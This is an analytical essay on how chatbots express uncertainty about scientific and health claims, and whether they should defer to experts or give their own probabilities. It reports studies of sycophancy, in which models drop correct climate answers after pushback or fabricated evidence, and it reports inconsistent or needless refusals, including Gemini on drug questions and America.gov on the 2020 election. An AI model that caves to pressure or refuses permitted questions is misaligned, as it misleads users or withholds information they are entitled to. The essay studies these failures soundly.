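A single test can miss an error that a chatbot makes only some of the time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, therefore asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It published the first results in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer on one day in 20, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the error. If each day's answer is independent, 70 daily tests have only about a 3% chance of missing it.

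Fact-checkers scored the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged accuracy, how current the information was, consistency, fairness on civic questions, and "transparency", which includes expressing uncertainty and citing good sources.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the sensitive topics. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in which models made dozens of major errors in assessing false claims. The two exercises used different questions, so the better result here doesn't show that the models improved.

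The most relevant weakness was missing caveats. Several chatbots presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. This is the same mistake as applying the results of a trial of 120 adults to everyone with back pain. Adding "probably" would not fix it, because a Scottish reader needs to know that a rule applies only in England.

Chatbots also sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current and attributed claims to sources unevenly. In a handful of cases, their answers were clearly inconsistent from one time to another, which a person who asks only once can't notice. The benchmark has only 22 questions, mostly about British public life, so it can't establish how common these faults are elsewhere, but it does show that a correct answer one day is limited evidence that the chatbot will answer correctly the next.

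### Do chatbots ever say "we don't know"?

McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, argues that chatbots almost never answer "we don't know", even about treatments that hardly anyone has studied. His evidence deserves a careful check because he founded Metafact, a service that offers expert assessments of health claims and could gain customers if people came to distrust chatbots.

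His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only about one in ten treatments in a large sample of Cochrane reviews has high-certainty evidence.
2. Language models learn from text, and people write more about popular subjects and breakthroughs than about weak methods or retractions.
3. Training doesn't give a model a record of how good each study was.
4. When no study answers a question directly, a model fills the gap with plausible material from related subjects.
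5. Training also encourages a confident tone.
6. So a chatbot sounds equally sure about well-studied and thinly studied questions.

He also points out that nobody else sees the answer in a private chat, so nobody corrects it. This matters more as people turn to chatbots first. In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung describes relatives in South Korea who asked ChatGPT about their back pain, although they could easily have afforded a doctor.

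The account of how models learn is broadly right, but McNeil applies the Cochrane figure too broadly when he extends it to "the other 90% of health knowledge". Cochrane reviews seldom cover settled questions, which include many everyday health questions. Another 30% of the treatments had moderate-certainty evidence and 34% had low-certainty evidence, so GRADE's "probably" and "may" would fit them better than "we don't know". Counting how often chatbots say "we don't know" therefore doesn't measure whether they convey the state of the evidence.

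McNeil's main evidence about chatbots is the BMJ Open test, and he cites its finding that they declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts. But he also says that every question in the test had a clear evidence-based answer. A good chatbot should have answered all of them correctly, including the two that Meta AI declined, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The low number of refusals is therefore a poor guide to what chatbots do when the evidence is thin.

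The differences between subjects support his account better. It predicts worse answers on subjects with a lot of popular discussion and patchy research, and the chatbots did do worse on nutrition than on vaccines. But this could also be because developers took special care with vaccines and cancer, where mistakes attract attention, or because the nutrition prompts were harder. McNeil doubts that newer models would change the main finding, but doesn't test any.

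Some evidence suggests that chatbots do express doubt, at least about multiple sclerosis. *Evaluation of the performance of large language models* reports ratings of four chatbots' answers on that subject. On its criterion for indicating uncertainty, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok got a "yes" and Copilot a "partially". A single rating for each chatbot can't show whether it expressed doubt in the right places.

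Researchers could test McNeil's claim directly by asking current chatbots neutrally worded questions from recent Cochrane reviews, with equal numbers at each GRADE level, and then asking readers how certain each answer sounds. McNeil is right if the answers sound equally certain at every level, but he has overstated his case if they sound less certain as the evidence gets weaker.

### Too much doubt

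Chatbots can also make the evidence sound weaker than it is. *What do AI assistants tell users about tobacco harm*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines 40 answers about tobacco and nicotine products. In 7 of the 8 answers about heated tobacco, the author found "manufactured uncertainty", which means exaggerating the unknowns so that the evidence seems weaker than it is. Naming the most popular brand in the question made almost no difference.

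The sample is small, and the judgment depends on how much doubt the author thinks is appropriate. The science on heated tobacco isn't fully settled, because nobody has followed its users for several decades. But a smoker who asks about switching needs a comparison with cigarettes, whose dangers are beyond serious dispute. If the chatbot talks only about what scientists don't know, the smoker may conclude that the two products are equally harmful.

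Refusing to answer can have a similar effect. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes a test in which researchers asked Copilot and Gemini each question three times in identical wording. Gemini sometimes refused once, twice or all three times. The answers the chatbots did give were highly accurate but incomplete, so a patient who met a refusal probably missed useful information. Some developers design chatbots to refuse when uncertain, but inconsistent refusals to the same question are a poor guide to what doctors know.

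A general disclaimer does little to correct either fault, because it doesn't show which part of the answer is doubtful. A chatbot asked about heated tobacco could instead say that the long-term effects of heated tobacco are still uncertain, and that cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them.

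## How the wording of a question or instruction changes the answer

Two people who ask the same chatbot about the same treatment can get different answers because they asked in different ways. This isn't always a fault, since one of them may have supplied new evidence, or asked what experts think when the other asked what is true. The answer should stay the same only if they asked the same thing in different words.

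With the earlier made-up figures for magnesium and migraines, all of these answers are correct:

| Question | A correct answer |
|---|---|
| What is the scientific consensus on magnesium for migraines? | About eight in ten specialists accept that it works, but the rest are unconvinced |
| Does magnesium prevent migraines? | Probably, but only two small trials have tested it |
| How likely is it that magnesium prevents migraines? | About 70% |

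A model could give all three answers without contradicting itself, but not if it said that magnesium works and then put the probability at 20%. Asking for "the scientific consensus" also assumes that there is one, and a chatbot that accepts this may invent a consensus about a treatment that hardly anyone has studied.

Asking a question in two opposite forms is a simple way to find contradictions. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these, so this sum should be zero:

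bias = P(yes to "wrong?") + P(yes to "acceptable?") − 1

If a model says "yes" 60% of the time to a question and 55% of the time to its opposite, the total is 115%, so the model has a bias of 0.15 towards "yes" regardless of the question. When a simulated user pushed back, the models' answers shifted towards "no". Factual claims can be checked in the same way, by testing whether the probabilities a model gives for "magnesium works" and "magnesium doesn't work" add up to 100%.

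### Answering a question nobody asked

Models sometimes mistake one question for another. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten open models on prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. The prompts covered 1,000 statements, half of them true, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The table shows how much more accurate the models were when the statement was true.

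| Expression | Accuracy on true statements minus accuracy on false ones |
|---|---|
| I vaguely remember | +50 points |
| I am certain | +49 points |
| I believe | +28 points |
| I seriously doubt | −14 points |

The models often seem to have answered whether X was true. In 43% of a sample of their written reasoning, they mainly checked the facts. When they did this for a false statement, they answered correctly only 25% of the time, compared with 76% when they reasoned in other ways. That difference could have another cause, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. With four common expressions of belief, accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81% when the instructions told the models not to check facts, and fell to 37% when the instructions told them to check. Most of the models could therefore do the task but had misread it.

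Few people ask a chatbot what they themselves believe, and correcting a false belief is usually more helpful than confirming that someone holds it. But a model asked what experts think might make the same kind of mistake and report its own view of the claim instead. Although the experiment doesn't test this, it suggests that a user or developer can gain a lot by stating clearly which question the model should answer.

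### Adding "certainly" or "possibly"

Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that expressions of certainty and doubt in a prompt affected how often language models answered correctly. According to Nguyen and Salim, accuracy varied by up to 80% depending on the expression, and dropped when the expression conveyed great certainty. An expression of certainty adds no information about, for example, a country's capital, so it should not have affected the answer.

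In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested how the words "possibly" and "certainly" affect a model's calibration. For each of 7,731 facts, they wrote one sentence per possible answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They took the sentence to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, and that sentence's share of the total probability as its confidence. Then they inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into every sentence. Because the same word went into both true and false sentences, it gave no clue to the answer.

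Adding "possibly" brought confidence closer to accuracy more consistently than adding phrases such as "I'm 0% confident that". But the effects varied between models and didn't always match the meaning of the words. For example, "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in two Gemma 3 models trained to follow instructions.

Averaging over different wordings was a better remedy. Kissling and colleagues wrote each fact in five ways and averaged the model's confidence in its chosen answer, counting a wording as zero if it led to a different answer. For example, if four wordings lead to the same answer with 90% confidence and the fifth leads to another, the average is 4 × 0.9 / 5 = 72%. Averaging reduced the calibration error of Gemma 3 12B from 0.193 to 0.053, and that of Qwen3.5 9B from 0.114 to 0.034.

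The models had at most 12 billion parameters and chose from fixed lists of answers. The experiments measured the probabilities of sentences, not what the models would write in a conversation, so there is no reason to expect that adding "possibly" to a question will make a chatbot's reply better calibrated. Asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers is more promising.

### Better sources and better studies

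New evidence should change an answer, by an amount that depends on the quality of the study and the reliability of whoever reports it. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied these separately for 12 health claims, with four in each of these groups:

- clearly false, such as the claim that 5G signals break bonds in human DNA
- exaggerated, such as the claim that the ketogenic diet makes strict calorie counting largely obsolete
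- reasonable but too absolute, such as the claim that walking 10,000 steps a day has "zero" benefit beyond that of 7,500

Each model rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, then wrote a statement that contradicted its own view. Qi and Lerman showed it that statement again, now attributed to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO). They also attached one of four studies, from a pilot with 24 people and no control group to a randomised trial with 8,200 people that three laboratories had replicated. They tried all 16 combinations ten times each and calculated

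trust elasticity = points moved towards the new statement / (source level × study level)

where both levels run from 1 to 4. A model that moves two points because of a Reddit user's pilot study scores 2, while one that moves two points because of a WHO trial scores 0.125. These are the averages:

| Model | Clearly false | Exaggerated | Too absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
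| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Qi and Lerman conclude that the models were immune to persuasion on clearly false claims. Qwen held its position on 5G and on vaccines and autism under every combination. But the formula divides each shift by as much as 16, so a substantial shift in response to an impressive source can still get a low score. When the source was the WHO, the average shifts in their appendix were as large as two points towards the false claims.

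Some of the higher scores probably reflect better answers, as when a model becomes less sure that extra steps have "zero" benefit. If the WHO really had announced a replicated trial with 8,200 people, any sensible reader would reconsider. But the models had no evidence of the trial beyond the prompt, so the best response would be to say that such a trial would matter a great deal if it existed, and then search for it.

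The study descriptions were also vague about the findings. One template reported a "direct causal link" between stretching and athletic performance without specifying whether stretching helped or hurt. This makes the experiment a poor test of how well models weigh the quality of evidence.

Qi and Lerman's experiment is more informative about authority. They kept the cited study weak and compared the two less authoritative sources with the two more authoritative ones. Averaged over the 12 claims, the more authoritative source moved GPT-4o further in 75% of comparisons, but moved Llama further in only 34%. A pilot with 24 people and no control group is weak evidence whoever cites it, although it is reasonable to trust the WHO more than a stranger to describe a study accurately.

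Sustained deception misleads models more than a single invented citation does. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), researchers gave models three rounds of fabricated evidence for false claims. In the hardest setting, accuracy fell by between 43.8% and 82.5% of its original level. A model that had been right 90% of the time would then be right between 16% and 51% of the time.

### When the user sounds sceptical

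A user may also express doubt without offering any evidence. A common worry is that a chatbot will then respond with false balance instead of stating the settled science. Cheon (2026) tested this in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* by collecting 135,000 responses from three small open models. The models were asked the same questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution by a user who sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

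The models' answers to strong sceptics had barely more false balance than their answers to neutral users. In Llama 3.1 8B's answers about climate change, phrases that assert the consensus were nearly three times as common with strong sceptics as with neutral users. They were moderately more common with sceptics in Qwen2.5 7B's answers and about equally common with both groups in Mistral 7B's. Another model compared pairs of Llama's answers and rated the reply to the sceptic more assertive 64% of the time.

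However, with a strongly sceptical user, Llama asserted the consensus more often when correcting climate myths but less often when correcting vaccine myths.

In five-turn conversations that grew more sceptical about the climate and ended in conspiracy theories, Llama's average assertiveness barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54. But the average hid a drop of 0.38 in its assertiveness about established facts and a rise of 0.50 in its assertiveness when correcting myths. Cheon cautions that this part of the study used few questions, but it still gives a good reason not to rely on single-message tests.

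Cheon also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon infers that Mistral's answers stayed about the same because its internal state barely reflected the user's doubt. This explanation fits Mistral's behaviour in the longer conversations, where its answers began to change. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial ones may behave differently.

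### When the user disputes a correct answer

In November 2026, UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, and University College London presented a study of up to 33 leading models at the COP31 climate conference. The models correctly answered about 90% of neutral questions about climate science (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026). They did worse on tasks that required judgment. Even the strongest models could tell whether evidence supported or contradicted a claim only 71% to 77% of the time (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026).

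The language of the question also affected the results. Five models averaged 88.6% on questions in English and 78.3% on the same questions in Swahili.

In a UNESCO study, researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by offering fabricated evidence. Every model changed its answer on at least some questions, and some endorsed the false claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points across the models, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026).

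About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. Kitson incorrectly describes this as eight in ten models changing their answers. If accuracy fell by 33 points in total, about 26 of those points were lost when the user had only disagreed. This doesn't show that invented evidence is less persuasive than disagreement, because the answers easiest to change had already changed before the evidence appeared.

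A user's disagreement deserves a little weight, since people probably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose users dispute 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An objection then cuts the odds that the answer is right to a third of what they were. A model that was 95% sure should drop to 86%, and one that was 99.9% sure should drop to 99.7%. Neither should reverse its answer. If the same person objects again without a new reason, the second objection adds almost no evidence.

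The figures in news reports are averages across all 15 models, so they don't help a user choose between chatbots. An average fall of 33 points could mean that every model fell by about that much, or that some lost most of their correct answers and others very few. Huang and Zhang give good reason to expect large differences. They tested 11 commercial models, including some released in 2026, mostly on moral questions. After each model answered, a simulated user either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the answer without giving an opinion. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models changed their answers after these replies than when the user just asked again.

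| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The average correlation between the models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure was −0.01, so a model's resistance to one kind barely predicts its resistance to the other. Neither kind swayed Claude Opus 5, even on questions it had answered inconsistently. In most of the other models, pressure had a much larger effect on such questions.

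These results may help explain why users' doubts didn't sway Cheon's models but did sway UNESCO's. Cheon's users sounded sceptical when they asked a question, whereas UNESCO's users rejected an answer they had already received. The models and the scoring also differed, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

Models sometimes change their answers when they are simply asked the same question again. Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time in one condition. Researchers measuring the effect of pushback need to subtract these changes, or they will mistake ordinary inconsistency for sycophancy.

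A test that challenges only correct answers would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers, even the wrong ones. When pressed on Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions, one model redid the calculation and corrected its errors, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) therefore scores both sycophancy (giving in too easily) and stubbornness. GPT-5 was the only model in that study with low scores on nearly all tests of both.

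Researchers disagree about whether more capable models are better at resisting misleading suggestions. In the study with GPT-5, models that knew fewer of the answers tended to give in more. But on the probability exercises in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), resistance was only weakly related to ability. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the exercises, yet became highly vulnerable when a wrong suggestion came with a justification written by another model. Both findings may be right, because a fluent wrong argument is harder to dismiss than a bare objection.

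### Asking for the consensus or asking for a probability

These experiments show that wording can matter a great deal, but none of them compares a model told to "follow the scientific consensus" with one told to give the probability that a claim is true. Here is an experiment that would:

1. Collect several hundred claims that researchers are about to test in large trials or replications, so that the answers aren't yet in any model's training text. Survey specialists about each claim, and have reviewers rate the existing evidence with GRADE.
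2. Include plenty of claims that specialists accept on thin evidence. If one consensus in 50 is wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain only about four failures.
3. Ask each model whether the claims are true under four instructions: none, "follow the scientific consensus", "give the probability that the claim is true", and "report what experts think, then give your own probability". Write each instruction in five ways, to check that the differences between instructions are larger than those between wordings of the same one.
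4. Show the answers to readers and ask them how likely each claim is. Some answers will contain no number, and this puts them all on the same scale.
5. When the trials finish, score each reader's estimate by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim held up and 0 if it didn't. This is the *Brier score*, and lower is better.
6. Repeat the test with users who dispute right and wrong answers, and with users who simply ask again.

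*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorts objections by what they attack: the claim ("That's completely false"), the evidence ("That's baseless"), or the model's competence ("Your reasoning is flawed"). An objection to the evidence gives a model the best reason to explain what the studies found.

Two invented cases show why the result is hard to guess. In both, nearly all specialists accept the claim, and readers who hear about the consensus think the claim is 95% likely to be true.

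| Case | Average score with the consensus | Average score with the model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence: 70% of such claims hold up, and the model says 70% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Strong evidence: 97% of such claims hold up, but the model says 60% | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Asking the model for a probability works better when the evidence is thin, specialists agree more than it justifies, and the model is well calibrated. Telling the model to follow the consensus works better when the evidence is strong and the model badly underrates a claim that specialists have good reason to accept. The experiment would measure how often each case occurs, which may well differ between fields such as nutrition and chemistry.

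The survey could also show that the instructions have less effect than their wording suggests. A model might give the same figure whether someone asks how many experts accept a claim or how likely the claim is to be true. This would show up in a set of claims that nearly all specialists accept but only 70% of which hold up, because a model that understood both questions would give two clearly different numbers.

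## Whether an AI system should report expert positions or its own probability

When someone asks whether a claim is true, a model has to choose whether to report the specialists' view, give its own probability, or give both and describe the evidence. On most questions the choice hardly matters, because the specialists are right and the model's estimate agrees with their view. It matters when the two differ, as when nearly all specialists accept a claim but the model's estimate is 70%, because one of them may be badly wrong.

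### What developers and the US government ask for

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes how it wants them to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's uncertainty should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and not to sound more or less confident than it is. They call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

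However, they also worry that Claude could affect society far more than any one person could if it nudged everyone it talks to towards its own views. They therefore want Claude to be wary of promoting its views and to avoid contributing to a "homogenization of views". Claude may still share an opinion or call a claim false, as long as it helps people weigh the evidence for themselves. A bare "70%" doesn't do this, because it gives everyone the same figure and no way to check it. An answer needs to include reasons to satisfy both demands.

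OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, has more detailed rules. On factual questions, models should give "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there are several perspectives, models should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI doesn't specify whether acceptance or evidence should count for more when the two differ, as when a treatment is popular with doctors but hardly tested.

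OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes of an answer, from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

When a model should hedge also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −10 and −20 points. A model then does best by giving no answer when it is less than 56% sure, hedging between 56% and 83%, and answering plainly above that. If the question is about the dose of a drug, and the wrong answers are worth −50 and −200 points instead of −10 and −20, the thresholds rise to 86% and 99%. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI similarly tells models to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. It also tells them to use phrases such as "I think" by default and to avoid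 percentages unless someone asks for them.

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values. One is honesty, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, so the default against percentages may not have survived. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, and noted that OpenAI still relies on rules of action, whereas Anthropic puts more emphasis on character.

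According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant when a user asks about "the scientific consensus" on a treatment that few people have studied, because the question assumes a consensus that may not exist.

Both companies describe aims that their models don't always meet. OpenAI calls its document partly a target for future behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how well its models follow the document.

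In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for language models bought by US federal agencies. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars it from favouring what the order describes as ideological dogmas. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts, obtain documents about how each model works, and give users a way to report bad answers.

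All three sets of rules require a model to be truthful and honest about uncertainty, so inventing a consensus would violate all of them. They differ on what the model should do when an official body contradicts the evidence. Anthropic wants it to follow the evidence. OpenAI wants it to rely on "reliable sources", which leaves it to judge whether an agency is still reliable. The order doesn't rank sources, and the buyer who decides whether a model is truthful enough may be the agency whose position is in doubt.

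### The case for deferring to experts

Someone who thinks that a chatbot should report what experts believe, and keep its own estimate to itself, can argue as follows:

1. A group of qualified people usually judges better than one of its members.
2. A model's own probabilities are unreliable.
3. One model's mistakes reach millions of people.
4. A model can report what experts think more reliably than it can judge the claim itself.
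5. So it should report the experts' position and leave its own estimate out.

The claim about groups has a mathematical basis. Suppose three specialists give a true claim probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.12. Their average forecast is 70%, which has a squared error of 0.09. The squared error of the average forecast always equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so it can't be larger than the members' average.

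The group's estimate can be worse than its best member's, though, and here the specialist who said 90% was more accurate than the group. A model that judged evidence as well as the best specialists could lose accuracy by deferring to the average one. A model is also not much like a lone judge, because it has learned from the writing of thousands of experts, and a sensible estimate already treats their agreement as evidence. "Its own probability" should therefore mean the probability after taking the experts' view into account.

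There is plenty of evidence that models' probabilities are unreliable, especially the percentages they write about their own answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Lancet study in which even the most reliable chatbot treated more than 10% of fabricated claims as true, and the worst accepted more than half. Developers have since updated many of those models. As models improve, their probabilities will become more reliable on questions with known answers, but on open scientific questions it will still be hard to tell whether to trust a model's estimate of 70%.

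The Inquirer cites a survey of about 5,600 Americans in which one in four used chatbots for health information. Such wide use matters because people who rely on the same chatbot can share its mistakes. Suppose every doctor is wrong about one question in ten, independently of the others. A patient who asks two doctors will hear two wrong answers 1% of the time. If both doctors rely on the same chatbot, which is also wrong one time in ten, the patient will hear two wrong answers 10% of the time, and the agreement will make them more convincing.

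This risk applies to any source everybody relies on, including an official one. If every chatbot repeats the same agency's web page, a mistake on that page spreads just as widely. Deferring to experts reduces the risk only when they have different methods and backgrounds, because a hundred experts who share one source may be worth only a few independent opinions.

Experts' views are plausibly easier to report than to improve on when someone has measured them. A reader can check "97% of climate papers that took a position endorsed human causation" against the published count, so mistakes are easier to find and correct than in a model's own estimate, which the reader has nothing to check against. For most questions, however, nobody has surveyed the experts. A model must then infer their views from papers and guidelines, which requires much of the same judgment as assessing the claim itself.

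Another argument for deference is that it makes a model harder to manipulate. Askell and Carlsmith note that clear rules make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly, and the same holds for beliefs. A model that may depart from the experts whenever it finds an argument convincing can be misled by anyone who can write a convincing argument. UNESCO's tests showed that this danger is practical, since users talked models out of correct answers about the climate.

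Together, these are strong reasons for including the experts' position in the answer, but weaker reasons for leaving out the model's estimate. Readers who see both can discount the estimate, but if it is left out, they can't tell that the model found a problem with the experts' position.

### The case for the system's own probability

Official positions can lag behind the evidence. In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists supported an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton for health authorities to recognise airborne spread, but the organisation's public advice didn't clearly do so until 2021. A chatbot that reported its own estimate, or the dispute among researchers, could have led users to open windows much earlier than one that only repeated official advice.

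Official bodies sometimes have good reasons to wait, as with the heart drugs of the 1980s. Models also lag, because their training text ends at a certain date. During the same pandemic, many people outside the official bodies were confidently wrong about cures, and a general distrust of official advice would have misled a model more often than it helped.

Positions can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. When the CDC reversed its wording on vaccines and autism, a model that deferred to the agency would have changed its answer immediately. This is a reason not to defer to an institution, but a much weaker reason not to defer to researchers, most of whom did not change their minds. People who argue about "deference" often don't say which they mean.

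Another argument for reporting a probability is that labels such as "experts accept this" don't show how likely a claim is. That label could describe a claim that is 80% likely or 99.9% likely, and some decisions depend on the difference. Expert positions also tend to concern people in general. A 70-year-old who takes a diuretic and wakes at four every morning may want to know whether magnesium would help, and no panel has issued a statement on that combination. A chatbot that may only report expert positions has to either refuse to answer or apply a general statement to a case it doesn't fit, whereas people want it to use some judgment.

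The hardest question for those who think an AI system should report its own probability is how often the system is right when it disagrees with experts. Suppose experts accept 2,000 claims, of which 1,900 are true and 100 are false. A fairly good model spots 60 of the false claims but wrongly doubts 95 (5%) of the true ones. It therefore disagrees with the experts 155 times and is right in 60 of those cases, or 39%.

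| Policy | Wrong answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the experts | 100 |
| Reverse the experts' answer whenever the model disagrees | 135 |

Overruling the experts makes the model less accurate here, but its disagreement still lowers the chance that the experts are right from 95% to 61%. Its agreement raises that chance to 98%. A model in this position should report the experts' view and say that it has unusual doubts about it and why, without announcing that the experts are wrong.

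These rates are invented, and no one has measured them for current models. If a model spotted 90 of the 100 false claims and wrongly doubted only 1% of the true ones, it would be right in 90 of its 109 disagreements, and following its judgment would cut the errors from 100 to 29. How much a model should rely on its own probability over expert positions therefore depends on its record in that field. A developer should have to show such a record before letting the model overrule experts.

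### The America.gov test

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a public chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that it was built with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Trump presented it as a replacement for searching tens of thousands of government websites and more than 10,000 forms.

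Using only official sources is sensible when an official body decides the answer. If the State Department sets the fee for a passport, its figure is correct, and a model should not offer its own estimate. Whether a vaccine causes autism is a different kind of question, because the answer does not depend on what any agency says.

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician and journalist Céline Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. She found that it got some things right and others wrong. Thirty-seven questions from one person can't establish an error rate, but the chatbot is a hard case both for reporting expert positions and for reporting its own probability, because its health answers cite agencies that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs, including the CDC. On the day it launched, Kennedy said AI could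 give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" and would "free us from medical tyranny".

If someone asks America.gov whether vaccines cause autism, a chatbot that defers to official sources will find the CDC's page, whose heading and text contradict each other. The chatbot could quote either one accurately, and the user's impression would depend on which it chose. A chatbot that defers to researchers would report that large studies have found no link, but many of those researchers work outside the government, so the rule about sources could exclude them.

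The probability a model reports depends on both its training and the pages it retrieves while answering. Models such as Gemini and Grok were trained on a vast amount of text before anyone connected them to government pages, so their training could lead them to rate a link as very unlikely. But if a model's owner restricts the search to agencies that share one view, the estimate may move towards that view. A user who sees only "about 10%" can't tell whether the figure came from the studies or from the selection of pages.

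Someone who controls a model's sources can also present an official position as an independent second opinion. Kennedy argued in his speech that AI frees people from having to obey experts, which is a version of the case for having the system report its own probability. But the chatbot launched that day drew its health answers from his own department.

His example at the same event was that AI may tell people a vaccine doesn't prevent infection and transmission. "Prevent" can mean stopping every case or making cases less common, and a vaccine can do only the second. Giving the size of the reduction would help a patient more than a slogan about protecting grandmothers or a flat "no".

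The US government's new AI chatbot first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Within days, it stopped answering some political questions, though it continued to debunk other Trump claims (The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026). *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that some users got answers while others got refusals.

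Refusing to say who won an election is hard to reconcile with the government's principle of truth-seeking. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is reported to have helped build America.gov, but OpenAI's 2025 rules describe refusal to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda". Anthropic lets businesses that use Claude tell it to decline certain questions, but not to give users false information that could deceive them. That is a reasonable minimum, because a user who is confidently told something false has no reason to look elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

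Neither policy protects users from an owner who controls the sources. The best protection is for the AI system to say whose position it is reporting and describe the studies behind it. If America.gov replied that the CDC now disputes the statement, that the American Academy of Pediatrics rejects the CDC's view, and that studies of millions of children found no link, the user could see the conflict and look into it.

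### Reporting the three quantities separately

A third policy is to report expert agreement, the strength of the evidence and the probability as separate things. The climate panel and American intelligence agencies already do part of this. For a chatbot, the policy would mean answering these questions in whatever order suits the reader:

- How likely is the claim to be true, and how large is the effect?
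- What kind of evidence supports it, and could a new study easily change the answer?
- Do the people qualified to judge it agree, and has anyone actually asked them?

The main advantage of reporting expert opinion, the evidence and the model's own probability together is that readers can see conflicts between them, which an answer giving only one would hide. If an answer says "Most specialists accept this, but only two small trials have tested it," readers learn that the specialists may be relying on something other than trials. If it says "I think this is 60% likely, although nearly all specialists accept it," they learn that either the model or the specialists have made a mistake.

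Reporting both the experts' position and the model's own estimate also meets the main concerns of both sides. The model can't quietly replace the experts' position with its own, and it doesn't have to imply agreement with a view it considers doubtful. This matters for honesty as well as accuracy, because Askell and Carlsmith count technically true statements and selective emphasis as deception if they are meant to create a false impression. A model that assigns a claim a 40% probability and replies only that "experts agree" comes close to this kind of deception.

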